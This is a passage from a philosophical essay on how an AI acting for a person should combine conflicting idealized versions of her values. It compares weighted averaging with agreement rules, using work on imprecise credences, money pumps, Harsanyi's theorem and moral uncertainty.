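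However, the weighted AI takes both offers only if p is between 0.4 and 0.6. At p = 0.3, it sends Ana on the field season, which is worth 7.5, and turns down the leave, which is worth -2.5. According to extrapolation 3, she is then 10 units worse off than if the AI had done nothing. Precise weights keep the AI from refusing both offers, but they don't ensure that it takes the two together, which each extrapolation ranks above taking neither.

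### Looking ahead to the second choice

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler points out that Elga's premise goes further than the familiar principle that one shouldn't choose an option when another is better in every case. The agent decides about bet A and later about bet B, so she never chooses between taking both and taking neither. If she knows that bet B is coming, she should also consider what she will do about it when she values bet A, which the calculation for a single bet leaves out.

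Under maximin, looking ahead solves the problem. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the case with a credence range from 0.1 to 0.8. If the agent has already taken bet A, she would add bet B, because adding it guarantees her $5, while refusing it has a lowest expected value of 0.8 × (-10) + 0.2 × 15 = -$5. If she has refused bet A, she would also refuse bet B, because its lowest expected value is -$7.50. Since she can foresee both of these choices at the start, she is in effect choosing between $5 and nothing, so she takes bet A.

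Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not rule out maximin, but replies that maximin has other odd results, such as sometimes requiring a person to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose someone can bet on a fair coin that has already landed, winning $15 for heads and losing $10 for tails. The bet has an expected value of $2.50. Before she decides, a friend offers to tell her whether the coin "matches" some claim, meaning that it landed heads and the claim is true, or tails and the claim is false. She knows nothing about the claim, so her credence in it runs from 0 to 1. Once she learns whether the coin matches, her credence in heads also runs from 0 to 1. The bet's lowest expected value then falls to -$10, so she refuses it. If she foresees this, under maximin she should pay anything up to $2.50 to stop her friend from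 telling her.

The errata also make the midpoint rule look worse. Elga had assumed that a person who follows it bets like someone with precise credences, but Sarah Moss found an example in which she does not. This can happen when exactly one of three horses will win and a person's credence that each will win runs from 0 to 1. Every midpoint is one half, so she would pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on each horse, spending $1.50 to get back $1.

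Chandler proves that maximin makes the agent take at least one bet, whatever her credence range, if she knows her own credences, is sure they won't change, is sure she will choose rationally later, and remembers what she did. He also proves that Levi's and Walley's rules can let her refuse both bets under the same conditions. For example, suppose one of her probability functions is certain that H is true, another is certain that it is false, and she thinks she is equally likely to take or refuse bet B. By the function that is certain of H, taking bet A is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (-10) = -$2.50 and refusing it is worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = $7.50, so both rules let her refuse it. When she is then offered bet B, refusing has the higher expected value by the other function, so she may refuse that too.

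Since the permissive agreement rule works like Walley's, this defence of imprecision does not extend to an AI that follows it. Looking ahead doesn't help an AI that follows the strict rule either, if it compares each act with doing nothing from that moment on. Suppose it has signed Ana up for the field season. Adding the leave would lower the value by 10 units on extrapolation 1, so it would refuse. It would also refuse the leave if it had turned down the field season. Since it expects to refuse the leave whatever it does first, it judges the field season alone and rejects it because of extrapolation 3.

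Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga relies on principles of rationality that are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Moss questions the intuition behind Elga's premise. As Mahtani reports, Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2015) describes cases with the same structure in which the agent changes her mind between the two bets, usually over a longer time and with evident effort. We don't find her irrational for refusing both.

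Mahtani accepts this but thinks it doesn't affect Elga's case, because the bets there come in quick succession and concern something hardly worth agonizing over. Moss's point may matter more for Ana. If the field season and the leave came up five years apart, Ana could refuse the first for her father's sake and the second for the sake of her work, and we would probably say that she had changed. It would be harder to excuse her AI this way, because it uses the same two extrapolations throughout.

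### Mahtani's stronger version

Mahtani also argues that looking ahead fails for most people with imprecise credences, because they can't predict what they will do. Suppose you can buy a ticket that returns $1 if it rains at midday in London on a certain date years away. You would gladly pay one cent for it and refuse to pay 99. At 45 cents you might waver, then decide on a whim or by tossing a coin. With the same evidence and preferences, you could easily have decided the other way. She compares this to guessing whether a jar you saw briefly holds at least 150 sweets.

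Someone with a precise credence wavers over a bet at only one price, whereas someone with a range from 0.1 to 0.8 typically wavers at every price in between. Mahtani takes this instability as the mark of an imprecise credence. Such a person might also buy two tickets at ten o'clock, then refuse both if the bookmaker lost the slips and offered them again five minutes later. When she is offered bet A, she can't work out what she will do about bet B, so she can't do the calculation that saved maximin.

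She therefore asks for a rule that allows unstable behaviour in general but still makes it irrational to refuse both bets. Maximin fails the first requirement if we take it literally, because it settles almost every choice. The proposals about plans and sequences can meet both requirements if they apply only when the choices belong together, though Sally's case remains a problem for them. Elga's own view also has a problem. Sensible people waver all the time, yet they would never refuse both bets. If precise credences explain why refusing both is plainly stupid, then this ordinary wavering must be plainly stupid too.

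This version of the argument depends on facts about people that a designer need not reproduce in an AI. Mahtani allows for an unusual agent who always accepts when her evidence and preferences don't settle the matter, and whose behaviour is therefore stable. A designer can give an AI a tie-breaking rule like this for it to use when planning ahead. An AI that follows the strict rule already has one, since it refuses whenever the extrapolations disagree. But an arbitrary tie-breaking rule is no better justified than an arbitrary weight, so a designer who adopts such a rule loses part of the reason for avoiding weights.

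### Choosing whole plans

A simpler answer is to have the agent choose among complete plans from the start. Grilo (2026) endorsed Elga's conclusion in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 10 July post on the Effective Altruism Forum that started an argument about this answer. One commenter, Evan LaForge, wrote that someone who knows that both bets are coming has four options: take only bet A, only bet B, both, or neither. Taking both is better than taking neither whatever happens, so she should rule out taking neither, and she can do this without any credence in H.

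Michael St Jules replied on 11 July with an argument that doesn't require the agent to commit to a plan. If she refuses bet A and can't be sure of taking bet B later, she might end up refusing both, which can't happen if she takes bet A. So taking bet A leads to a better result in some cases, and in the others she can't rank the results. He proposed that she ignore the cases she can't rank and take bet A. Grilo objected that imprecise credences are supposed to leave her free to refuse it. St Jules answered that they do when bet A is the only bet on offer, but needn't when she knows another bet will follow.

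His answer is fair, but the argument depends on ignoring every comparison that the agent can't make, which is itself a substantial principle. It would also serve Ana badly. Her AI would take whichever offer came first, just because it came first, and could then refuse the second. If it signed her up for the field season and stopped there, it would avoid the one outcome that is worse than the package on both extrapolations, but it would bring about one that extrapolation 3 scores at -10, which is the kind of outcome that a designer attracted to the strict rule most wants to prevent.

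The strict rule gives a better result when the AI applies it to whole plans. Of the three plans that involve doing something, only the package beats doing nothing on both extrapolations. But the AI then has to carry the plan through. After the field season, stopping is better on extrapolation 1, so an AI that compares each act with doing nothing from that point on would stop.

This problem disappears if the AI compares every outcome with what would have happened had it never acted. After the field season, stopping leaves Ana at 15 and -10, which fails the strict test, and adding the leave brings her to 5 and 5, which passes. If the AI had turned down the field season, the leave alone would fail. An AI that acts whenever some option passes can work this out in advance, so it takes the field season and then the leave, without needing a rule against breaking plans. Its two situations also differ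 in a way that matters to Ana, because the leave makes up for a loss on extrapolation 3 only if the AI has already caused that loss by taking the field season. Mahtani defends maximin in much the same way against the charge of treating identical choices differently, since adding bet B is safe only for someone who has already taken bet A.

The AI still has to expect the second offer. If the leave comes through with probability q, taking the field season has an expected score of 5q - 10(1 - q) on extrapolation 3, which is positive only if q is above 2/3. If the employer is less reliable than that, the strict AI turns down the field season, and it turns down the leave too if it is then offered. Someone who thinks an AI should not gamble with Ana's family life will think the AI decided correctly and was unlucky.

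Elga's use of Sally relies on separability, the principle that what an agent should do now depends only on what it can still bring about. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that if an agent's choices in every possible sequence of decisions depend only on the available consequences, and it treats the rest of each sequence as if it were the whole, as separability requires, then its choices reveal complete preferences. An AI with incomplete preferences must therefore let its past affect some of its choices. People readily do this with promises and debts, and it does not seem strange for an AI to consider what it has already done to someone.

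### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi, the economist whose ideal-advisor conditions came up at the start, proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to lead to weights without any bets. He was writing about a society and its members. With Ana's extrapolations in place of the members and her AI in place of society, the theorem has these premises:

- Each extrapolation ranks lotteries in line with the axioms of expected utility theory.
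- The AI's own ranking of lotteries also satisfies those axioms.
- If every extrapolation counts two lotteries as equally good, so does the AI, and if every extrapolation prefers one lottery to another, so does the AI.

The AI therefore ranks options by a weighted sum of the extrapolations' utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.

The proof starts from the fact that every lottery over Ana's options has three scores, one per extrapolation. An even chance of A or C, for example, scores 7.5, 7 and 2.5. Two lotteries with the same three scores are equally good on every extrapolation, so the AI must count them as equally good. The value it assigns to a lottery therefore depends only on the three scores. Because the AI maximizes expected utility, the value it assigns to an even chance of A or C must also be halfway between the values it assigns to A and to C. The only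 functions of three scores that preserve averages like this are weighted sums, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect choices. The weights can't be negative, because the AI could then prefer a lottery that all three extrapolations rank lower.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An AI with p = 0.1 and an AI with p = 0.9 both satisfy every premise, but one sends Ana abroad while the other gets her the flexible job. So the theorem doesn't show that any rational AI which respects agreement must already have plausibility weights, as a defender of the weighted rule would like to conclude.

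The theorem also doesn't make the weights probabilities. Suppose an AI gives each of the three extrapolations a weight of 1/3. We could multiply every score in extrapolation 3 by 10 and divide its weight by 10, and the AI would make the same choices. If we then adjusted the weights to sum to 1 again, extrapolation 3 would have a weight of 1/21, or just under 5%. So we can't tell from the AI's choices whether it thinks extrapolation 3 is fairly plausible, or very implausible but with ten times as much at stake. Assuming a common scale rules out this rescaling, but a weight could still express something other than plausibility, such as a designer's opinion about how much family should matter. Amartya Sen raised a related doubt about Harsanyi's use of the theorem to defend utilitarianism. He argued that a weighted sum of numbers that merely represent people's preferences need not be a sum of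 their welfare.

The second premise also assumes completeness, the only axiom that the agreement ordering of Ana's options violates. Someone who rejects completeness can therefore accept the theorem and keep the agreement ordering. Without completeness, similar reasoning leads at most to a set of weights rather than precise ones. Maximin is complete but avoids the conclusion by violating independence. If one option scores 10 and 0 and another scores 0 and 10, maximin ranks them equally but ranks a coin toss between them higher, because the toss scores 5 and 5 on average.

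### Trading in a circle

So the defender of precise weights needs an argument for completeness. The usual one is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, ending up with something worse than it started with.

Suppose Ana's AI has got her A+, a version of the flexible job (A) that scores half a unit higher than A on every extrapolation. This improvement is too small to settle how A+ ranks against the research post near home (B), so when B becomes available, the permissive rule allows the AI to swap A+ for B. Later A becomes available. A and B are also unranked, so the rule allows the AI to swap B for A. Ana has now moved from A+ to A and lost half a unit on every extrapolation, plus any fees she paid for the swaps.

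The weighted rule can't lead to this, because every swap has to raise W. A strict AI is also safe if it compares each act with doing nothing from now on, as in Bewley's theory of inertia. It gives up A+ only for something better on all three extrapolations, so no chain of trades can leave Ana with something worse. But a strict AI can be pumped if it compares each act with what would have happened had it never acted, which is how it secured the package for Ana. A+, B and A all beat her old job, so all three pass its test. This baseline helped with the two offers but does harm here, unless the AI also refuses to end up with an option when it could have had another that is better on every extrapolation.

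The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied to arguments of this kind in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He points out that results such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's show that a utility function represents any preferences that satisfy the axioms. They don't show that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms, and which therefore doesn't maximize expected utility, will end up with something worse than it could have had, though people often cite them as proof of this.

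Money pumps are a separate argument, and Thornley thinks an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid them by following a simple policy of never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Ana's AI may swap A+ for B, but it then refuses to swap B for A, because A is worse than A+ on every extrapolation. The policy never makes it act against a preference, since it has no preference between B and A.

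A critic can object, as Elga did with Sally, that an AI holding B should treat an offer of A the same whether or not it once held A+. Thornley's policy does violate this requirement, which is called separability. But the objection is weaker against a policy for an AI than against an account of what a rational person must do. A designer who compares the two policies before the AI starts work can see that forgetting what the AI has given up may leave Ana worse off on every extrapolation, and that remembering it takes almost no resources. The policy would not protect an AI that kept no record of its earlier decisions.

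The policy also handles Elga's bets. An agent who refuses bet A has given up the chance to have both bets, and having neither would be worse than having both, so she must take bet B. In Ana's case, the policy would make a permissive AI that had refused the field season take the leave, which extrapolation 1 scores at -10. The policy does what Thornley claims when it supplements the permissive rule, but a strict AI that followed it could still make Ana worse off on some extrapolation.

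### Uncertainty about values and uncertainty about facts

The arguments so far concern consistency between choices. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend weights differently. They argue that a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should choose the act with the highest expected value across the theories, at least when the theories' values are comparable. They call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness. It has the same form as the weighted rule, with moral theories in place of extrapolations and the person's credences in them as the weights. Their main reason is that people already handle uncertainty about facts this way, so anyone who wants to handle moral uncertainty differently needs to explain why.

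In one of their cases, a doctor, Susan, has a single dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole dose, she will live at half her healthy level of welfare, and if Charlotte gets it, she will recover completely. If Susan splits the dose, both will live at slightly less than half. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all. Suppose full health is worth 100 and each patient has 49 if Susan splits the dose.

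| What Susan does | If chimpanzees don't count | If they count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Anne the whole dose | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gives Charlotte the whole dose | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Splits the dose | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |

Most people would want Susan to split the dose, which is very nearly the best act on both views, though not the best on either. Averaging explains why, but agreement doesn't, because on one of the views giving Anne the whole dose is better than splitting it, if only by a single unit. If the baseline is letting both patients die, the strict rule permits either act. Susan's case supports averaging more strongly than Ana's, where the compromise comes out best only when p is in a narrow range.

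Now suppose Susan is sure that all welfare counts but unsure whether Charlotte, the chimpanzee, can still feel anything after an injury. If the odds were the same, the table would be unchanged, and few people would object to her averaging. It would be odd if she had to split the dose when she doubted a fact about Charlotte's brain, but were free to let Charlotte die when she doubted a moral claim with the same consequences.

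The analogy supports precise weights only if uncertainty about facts calls for precise credences. Elga and his critics disagree about whether it does. A person who thinks it reasonable to have a range of credences about the stranger's bag can accept the analogy and have a range for moral theories too. The analogy still gives her a reason to count the sizes of gains and losses, which the agreement rules ignore.

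Ana's case also differs from Susan's because the weights on Ana's extrapolations may not be credences. Susan thinks that one of the two moral views is true, so her even odds are credences about which one it is. Ana's extrapolations may disagree because her AI lacks a fact about her, such as how she would feel after a month of looking after her father. The weight on extrapolation 3 is then an ordinary credence, and the AI can treat it as Fred's helper treats a guess about the boxes. But the extrapolations may also disagree because her final values would depend on whether she nursed her father before or after studying the economics of foreign aid. If neither order is the right one, there is no unknown fact for the weight to be a credence about. An AI could still use a weight to express how defensible each reading of Ana is, but the analogy with uncertainty about facts would no longer be a reason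 to average.

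## Where would the weights come from, and are they arbitrary?

Under the weighted rule, Ana goes abroad if p, the weight on her family extrapolation, is 0.40, but gets the research post near home if p is 0.45. A designer who uses the rule should be able to explain why p has its value, and the explanation depends on what p measures.

### Ignorance and under-defined values

The simplest view is that p measures ignorance. Suppose "what Ana would want on reflection" refers to the result of one definite calculation that starts from her mind as it is today. Nobody has done the calculation, but its result is as fixed as the billionth digit of pi. Someone who hasn't looked up that digit can reasonably have a credence of 1/10 that it is a 7. Similarly, p would be the AI's credence that the calculation ends with extrapolation 3. This credence could be a good or bad estimate, and learning more about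 Ana would tend to improve it.

But Ana's mind may not determine a single calculation. In the essay *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor distinguishes being uncertain about one's idealized values from having under-defined values. A person's values are under-defined if there is no uniquely correct way to identify them, even given all the facts about her. She might finish reflecting with perfect information and still not know what to value. Or she might reach a firm conclusion every time, but a different one depending on small details of how she reflected. Under-definedness comes in degrees, and much of it doesn't affect what a person does.

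Gloor compares moral views to mountains. Someone looking into fog can't tell whether it hides one mountain or several, so she has reason to look harder. If the fog lifts and she sees several, it makes no sense to ask which is the correct one. She might still divide her allegiance between them, for example through a "moral parliament" that gives each view a share of the influence. Gloor points out that this would only be an ad hoc way of dealing with indecision and wouldn't reflect any factual uncertainty. The same is true of p if Ana's values are under-defined. The AI can put 0.45 into the formula, but the number is then a decision about how much say extrapolation 3 should have, and no discovery about Ana could show it to be inaccurate.

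The AI may not know which situation it is in. Suppose it is 60% confident that Ana's reflection would always end in the same place, and on that assumption its credence in extrapolation 3 is 0.3. If her reflection could end in different places, the AI has to stipulate a share for extrapolation 3. With a share of 0.5, p = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38, and Ana goes abroad. With a share of 0.7, p is 0.46, and she stays near home. The evidence about Ana is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the stipulation.

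### Counting where reflection ends

A designer could try to measure p by having the AI simulate Ana's reflection a thousand times, with small differences between the runs, and setting p to the fraction of runs that end with extrapolation 3. This fraction exists whether or not any endpoint is correct, so the method still gives a number if Ana's values are under-defined.

However, the fraction depends on how the simulation works. Gloor imagines a person reflecting in comfortable surroundings with a superintelligent adviser. She can experiment on copies of herself, for example by showing them the same ideas in a different order. She has to decide whether to have company, since years alone might distort her judgment, but friends might pull her towards their own values. She also has to decide whether to enhance her mind, and whether she would trust the person she became. Because the outside world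 is paused, she may never feel the urgency that leads some people to build their lives around a cause.

This last point matters for Ana because fewer of the runs may end with extrapolation 3 if her father doesn't need help while she reflects. Suppose 400 out of a thousand do when the simulation leaves him out, and 480 do when it includes him. The AI would choose the laboratory abroad (C) if he is left out and the research post near home (B) if he is included. Including him seems more faithful to her life, but it also exposes her to guilt, and she might not want guilt to decide the matter.

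A common endpoint can also be a bad one. Gloor imagines candy so delicious that people who taste it would give up everything else they value to get more, and might feel convinced of a candy-centred morality. If 90% of Ana's runs came across the candy, that morality would get a weight of 0.9. Any sensible designer would throw those runs out, but the weights would then depend on the designer's judgement of how good each route is, as well as on how many runs take it.

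### Grading the methods

The weight could instead measure how good the method behind each extrapolation is. Suppose extrapolation 3 comes from having a simulated Ana look after her father for a month, while the other two come from having her read about it. Extrapolation 3 might deserve a high weight if experience teaches more than reading, or a low one if a month of exhaustion distorts judgment. Both considerations at least bear on whether an AI should trust the result.

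The qualities we would use to grade the extrapolations are often the ones that made them admissible. If being fully informed and coherent makes an extrapolation admissible, all three qualify, so we can't use those qualities to rank them. A designer could favour the simplest extrapolation, but she would have to argue that simplicity should matter to Ana, who may not care much about it.

Even an agreed ranking of methods would not determine p. Suppose everyone accepts that the method behind extrapolation 3 is better than the other two. Then p could still be 0.35, in which case Ana goes abroad, or 0.9, in which case she gets the flexible job (A). To choose between these numbers, someone has to say how much better the method is, and it's not clear what would make one method twice as good as another.

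### Letting the present Ana decide

The weights could also come from Ana's present endorsement, with each ideal self getting as much authority as the actual Ana would give it if she could meet them all. The weights would then be her own, unlike weights based on frequencies or grades. The present Ana is ill-informed, which is why her wishes needed correcting, but every self she would be choosing among has already been corrected, so none of her options rests on a simple mistake like Fred's. Her ignorance could still distort the choice, for instance if she favoured the researcher because she didn't know how lonely she would be abroad.

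Gloor quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who holds that a person can choose to treat her hypothetical selves as authoritative to different degrees. That sounds like weighting, but people often decide who to be by committing to one possible self. Someone who turns down a powerful job because she doesn't want to become the person it requires is rejecting that self entirely, rather than giving it a partial weight such as 0.3. If Ana committed to research, p would be 0 and there would be nothing to average. Her commitment would also affect later extrapolations, since after five years abroad, any idealization of her would start from someone who had built a life there.

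The AI in our example can't ask Ana, so it has to predict which self she would choose. If it is 45% confident that she would choose the family one, then p is again a credence, this time about a choice the present Ana would make. There can be a fact about that choice even when no ideal self is the correct one, which makes endorsement the most promising source of weights when a person's values are under-defined. But it works only if her choice is stable. If she would choose research after a good day in the laboratory and family after a phone call with her father, the AI would have to decide which of those choices to use.

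### Equal weights and maximum entropy

A designer with no reason to favour any extrapolation may give them all the same weight, but weights chosen for that reason don't measure anything about Ana.

A more general version uses the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes popularized in statistics. The entropy of a set of weights is

H = -(w₁ log w₁ + w₂ log w₂ + … + wₙ log wₙ),

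and it is higher the more evenly the weights are spread. The AI picks the weights with the highest entropy that fit what it knows, so that it never claims more knowledge than it has. If it knows nothing relevant, the weights are equal. If it has learned only that p is at least 0.45, it sets p to exactly 0.45 and gives the other two extrapolations 0.275 each.

This principle produces a precise number even when the AI knows nothing about how to weigh Ana's extrapolations. The AI sets p to 1/3 and sends her abroad, just as it would if it had studied her for years and found good evidence that p was 1/3. Anyone who thinks the evidence about the stranger's bag of toothpaste and jellyfish is too thin for a credence of exactly 45% will object to the 1/3 for the same reason.

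### Dividing up the same views

Equal weights also depend on how the AI divides up the extrapolations. Suppose it examines extrapolation 3 more closely and finds three versions that differ only in which evenings Ana would spend with her father. All three give the options almost exactly the same scores as before. The AI now has five extrapolations with a weight of 1/5 each, so the family view's share of the weight has risen from 1/3 to 3/5.

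| Option | Weighted value, three extrapolations | Weighted value, five extrapolations |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A: flexible job near family | 5 | 5.4 |
| B: research post near family | 5.33 | 5.2 |
| C: research abroad | 6.33 | 3.4 |

The AI has moved from C to A without learning anything that matters to the choice.

The obvious fix is to treat near-copies as one view and split its weight among them, so that each family version gets 1/9. Maximum entropy can also do this if the AI starts from a set of reference weights r and, instead of maximizing H, minimizes the sum of wᵢ log(wᵢ/rᵢ). This keeps the new weights as close to the reference weights as the evidence allows. But the reference weights then have to come from somewhere else, because the principle is only a method for revising weights the AI already has.

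Deciding what counts as a copy is also hard. Ana's extrapolations 1 and 2 rank all four options in the same order, and their scores for A and B differ by only one unit. If they are two versions of a single research view, splitting the weight evenly between research and family gives p = 1/2, and A and B tie at 5.25, ahead of C at 4.5. An AI with equal weights therefore sends Ana abroad only if it counts extrapolations 1 and 2 separately.

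Voting has the same problem. Under the Borda count, each ideal self gives three points to its favourite of the four options, two to the next and one to the third. B and C then tie with six points, A has five, and doing nothing has one. If there are three family selves, A wins with eleven points, against ten for B and six for C. This kind of voting doesn't need a common scale, but the result still depends on how many selves vote.

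Neither agreement rule has this weakness. Adding a copy of a column doesn't change which options beat the baseline in every column, or which options lose to the same alternative in every column. A near-copy can change the result only if it ranks some pair of options differently from the original, in which case it represents a different opinion.

### Changing the units

The weighted rule is just as sensitive to the units. Suppose we keep equal weights on the three original extrapolations but multiply every score in extrapolation 3 by 10. A then averages 23, B 20.33 and C 3.33, so the AI again moves from C to A. A multiplier above 1.5 is enough to stop the AI choosing C, and one above 2 is enough to make it choose A. Rescaling doesn't affect the agreement rules, because they only compare scores within a column.

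The example assumes a common scale, which a designer would have to justify. She can't use MacAskill and Ord's case for averaging to do so, because in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) they apply it only to moral views whose units are already comparable.

In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli considers Ted Lockhart's proposal to create such a scale by fiat. In each decision, the best available option counts as equally good on every theory, and the worst counts as equally bad. Ana's scores run from 0 to 10 on the research extrapolations and from -1 to 6 on the family one, so to apply the proposal we rescale each column to run from 0 to 1. With equal weights, C narrowly wins with an average of 0.667, against 0.652 for B and 0.633 for A.

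Suppose Ana could also give up work to nurse her father full time, which scores -10, -10 and 5. No extrapolation ranks this above A, but it makes the research columns run from -10 to 10, which halves the differences between the other options in those columns. The averages become 0.817 for A, 0.802 for B and 0.667 for C, so adding this option leads the AI to get her the flexible job (A).

Sepielli's more basic objection is that Lockhart's rule imposes a comparison instead of discovering one. The rule can't be defended as treating the theories fairly, because theories aren't the kind of thing one can be fair to. Sepielli had earlier suggested looking for a ranking that the competing theories share and using it to compare them, but he now accepts Toby Ord and Brian Hedden's objection that this can lead to contradiction.

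For example, suppose Ana's extrapolations 1 and 3 agree that curing her back pain is worth twice as much as curing her hay fever, and that a year's sabbatical is worth twice as much as half a year's. But half a year's sabbatical is worth ten times as much as the hay fever cure on extrapolation 1, and only twice as much on extrapolation 3. So if the cures have the same value on both extrapolations, the sabbaticals can't. We would be equally justified in using either shared ranking to set the unit, but they give different units.

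Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, takes the units from the person instead. Makins proposes asking how much the decision maker would desire an option on the supposition that a theory is true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. For Ana, the AI would estimate how strongly she would want to go abroad supposing that extrapolation 1 is the right account of her, and how strongly she would want to avoid it supposing that extrapolation 3 is. Both numbers would describe one person's desires, so it is more plausible that they share a scale. But if these are the present Ana's desires, her unimproved wishes determine how much each improved self has at stake. If she is squeamish about illness, she may underrate how much caring for her father would matter to her on extrapolation 3.

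A larger unit has exactly the same effect as a larger weight. Even excellent evidence that p = 1/3 would therefore help a designer little unless she could also rule out that extrapolation 3 has twice as much at stake as the table shows.

### Can a claim about values have a probability?

Some people would object to giving p a number at all. Sepielli notes that few of us would mind someone saying there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, but many would be suspicious of a 35% chance that utilitarianism is true. Basic moral claims, if true, seem to be true necessarily and at all times. It's hard to see how one could be true in 35% of cases, so perhaps its probability can only be 0 or 1.

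The easiest reply is that a weight is a degree of confidence, and people hold moral views with varying confidence. Sepielli thinks this is correct but insufficient, because the confidence must also be reasonable. A Nazi's great confidence in his moral views does nothing to excuse him. Similarly, being very sure would not excuse an AI for derailing Ana's career.

Sepielli therefore uses what philosophers call epistemic probabilities. Someone who says that a candidate will win expresses a belief, but her claim is about the election and can be false whatever she believes. Similarly, someone who says that a win is 70% likely expresses partial confidence without talking about her own mind. Sepielli argues that moral claims can have intermediate probabilities of this kind, because considerations can support them without proving them. For example, the doctrine of double effect says that the difference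 between intending harm and merely foreseeing it matters morally. If the doctrine is false, there is one less reason not to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. That makes it more likely that one should push him, but not certain, because there may be other reasons against it.

One difficulty is separating the evidence from the question. When we assess the probability that a candidate will win an election, we can leave future events out of the evidence. But if we can work out every moral truth just by thinking, they all seem equally available as evidence, and given all of them, any moral claim has a probability of 0 or 1. Sepielli suggests that some moral truths may be harder to reach than others, which would let the easier ones serve as evidence for the harder ones. He doesn't develop the account of moral knowledge this would need.

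This defence suits Ana's case well as long as there is a fact about what she would want. If the AI learned that her love of research was mostly fear of disappointing an old supervisor, p should rise, though not to 1. But the defence supports the weighted rule less than it may seem to, because the rule needs a definite p, or at least a narrow range, and Sepielli says his view doesn't require precise probabilities.

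Côté (2023) raises a separate challenge in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, which presents impossibility results about acting under moral uncertainty. He argues that expected choiceworthiness, the moral counterpart of Ana's weighted value, is undefined on what he considers minimal and reasonable definitions of a moral theory. Ana's sum exists because it has three terms and every score is finite. Averages can fail to exist when a list is infinite. If the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... and an option scored 2, -4, 8, -16, ..., the terms would be 1, -1, 1, -1, ..., and the running total would alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

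A designer can avoid that kind of trouble by keeping the list of extrapolations short and the scores finite, but she then has to defend leaving out the rest. Côté also claims more broadly that any theory of deciding under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. If that carries over to extrapolations, replacing averaging with an agreement rule would not avoid such results, because an agreement rule is also a theory of this kind.

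### The case against a best guess

Even if a weight makes sense, the choice of a particular one may be arbitrary. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues similarly about people who want to do the most good for everyone. They haven't thought of many of the futures their actions could lead to, a problem he calls unawareness, so they can't list the futures and attach values. Their hunches about which strategy is better overall also don't account for the missing futures precisely enough to be reliable. Defensible ways of filling the gaps disagree about which strategy is better, and picking one of them would be arbitrary, so DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruists should suspend judgment. According to *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, informal rules of thumb do no better than formal models.

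The argument also applies to Ana. Suppose nothing in the AI's evidence favours p = 0.40 over p = 0.45. If the AI picks 0.40 and sends her abroad, any reason it could give would equally support picking 0.45 and keeping her near home.

The AI may also be unaware of some admissible extrapolations beyond the three it has found. Suppose it reserves 10% of the weight for those and divides the rest equally among the three. On the known extrapolations, C beats B by one unit on average, which contributes 0.9 to the comparison. If the missing ones favour B by more than 9 units on average, B wins. The AI can't calculate how much they favour B, and leaving them out amounts to assuming that it isn't more than 9 units. But an agreement rule has the same problem, because an option that passes the strict test on three extrapolations might fail it on a fourth.

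A critic can accept all this and still deny that the AI should suspend judgment, because a rough estimate can be enough to make a choice. I may not know whether a tree is 21 or 24 metres tall and still know that it is taller than my house. If everything the AI knows is compatible with any p from 0.2 to 0.4, it can't justify a precise weight, but every weight in that range makes C the best option. The arbitrariness affects Ana only if the range of defensible weights includes 3/7 or 1/2, where the best option changes. DiGiovanni thinks that for impartial altruists, the range of defensible values is nearly always too wide to favour either side. It may be much narrower for Ana, who is choosing between three jobs.

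### The boundary is also a judgment

The main reply in defense of weights is that the agreement rules also require a judgment, because someone has to decide which extrapolations are admissible. Each admissible extrapolation gets a full say, which under the strict rule means a veto, and the rest get none. This looks like a crude system of weights that allows only full weight or zero. If it is arbitrary to give extrapolation 3 a weight of 0.40 rather than 0.45, it seems at least as arbitrary to give one extrapolation a veto and no say to another that is almost as defensible.

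Sets of probabilities have the same problem. People often lack precise credences, and representing a person by a set of probability functions was meant to fix this. But Rinard (2014) argues in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* that the set gives the person a range with precise endpoints, which they don't have either. The endpoints can change what Ana's AI may do. Under Bewley's inertia, it can choose C if the range for p ends at 0.9, but not if the range ends at 0.95. Someone who finds it absurd to say that p is exactly 0.45 should find it just as hard to say that the range ends at exactly 0.9.

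We might try to avoid a sharp boundary by treating "admissible" as a vague word, like "bald" or "tall". *Vagueness and imprecise credence* (2019) treats "credence" this way, using a theory called supervaluationism. On this theory, a sentence containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. "A man with no hair is bald" is therefore true, while "a man with 5,000 hairs is bald" may be neither true nor false. The paper argues that this approach, unlike a set of probabilities, can also handle vagueness about where the borderline cases begin.

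In Ana's case, the AI would leave the baseline only for an option that passes the strict test under every reasonable boundary. This is also an agreement rule, but it requires agreement across boundaries. Any borderline extrapolation can therefore block an option, because at least one reasonable boundary includes it. The AI no longer has to decide whether a borderline extrapolation is admissible, but it acts less often as a result.

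### Are the two rules equally arbitrary?

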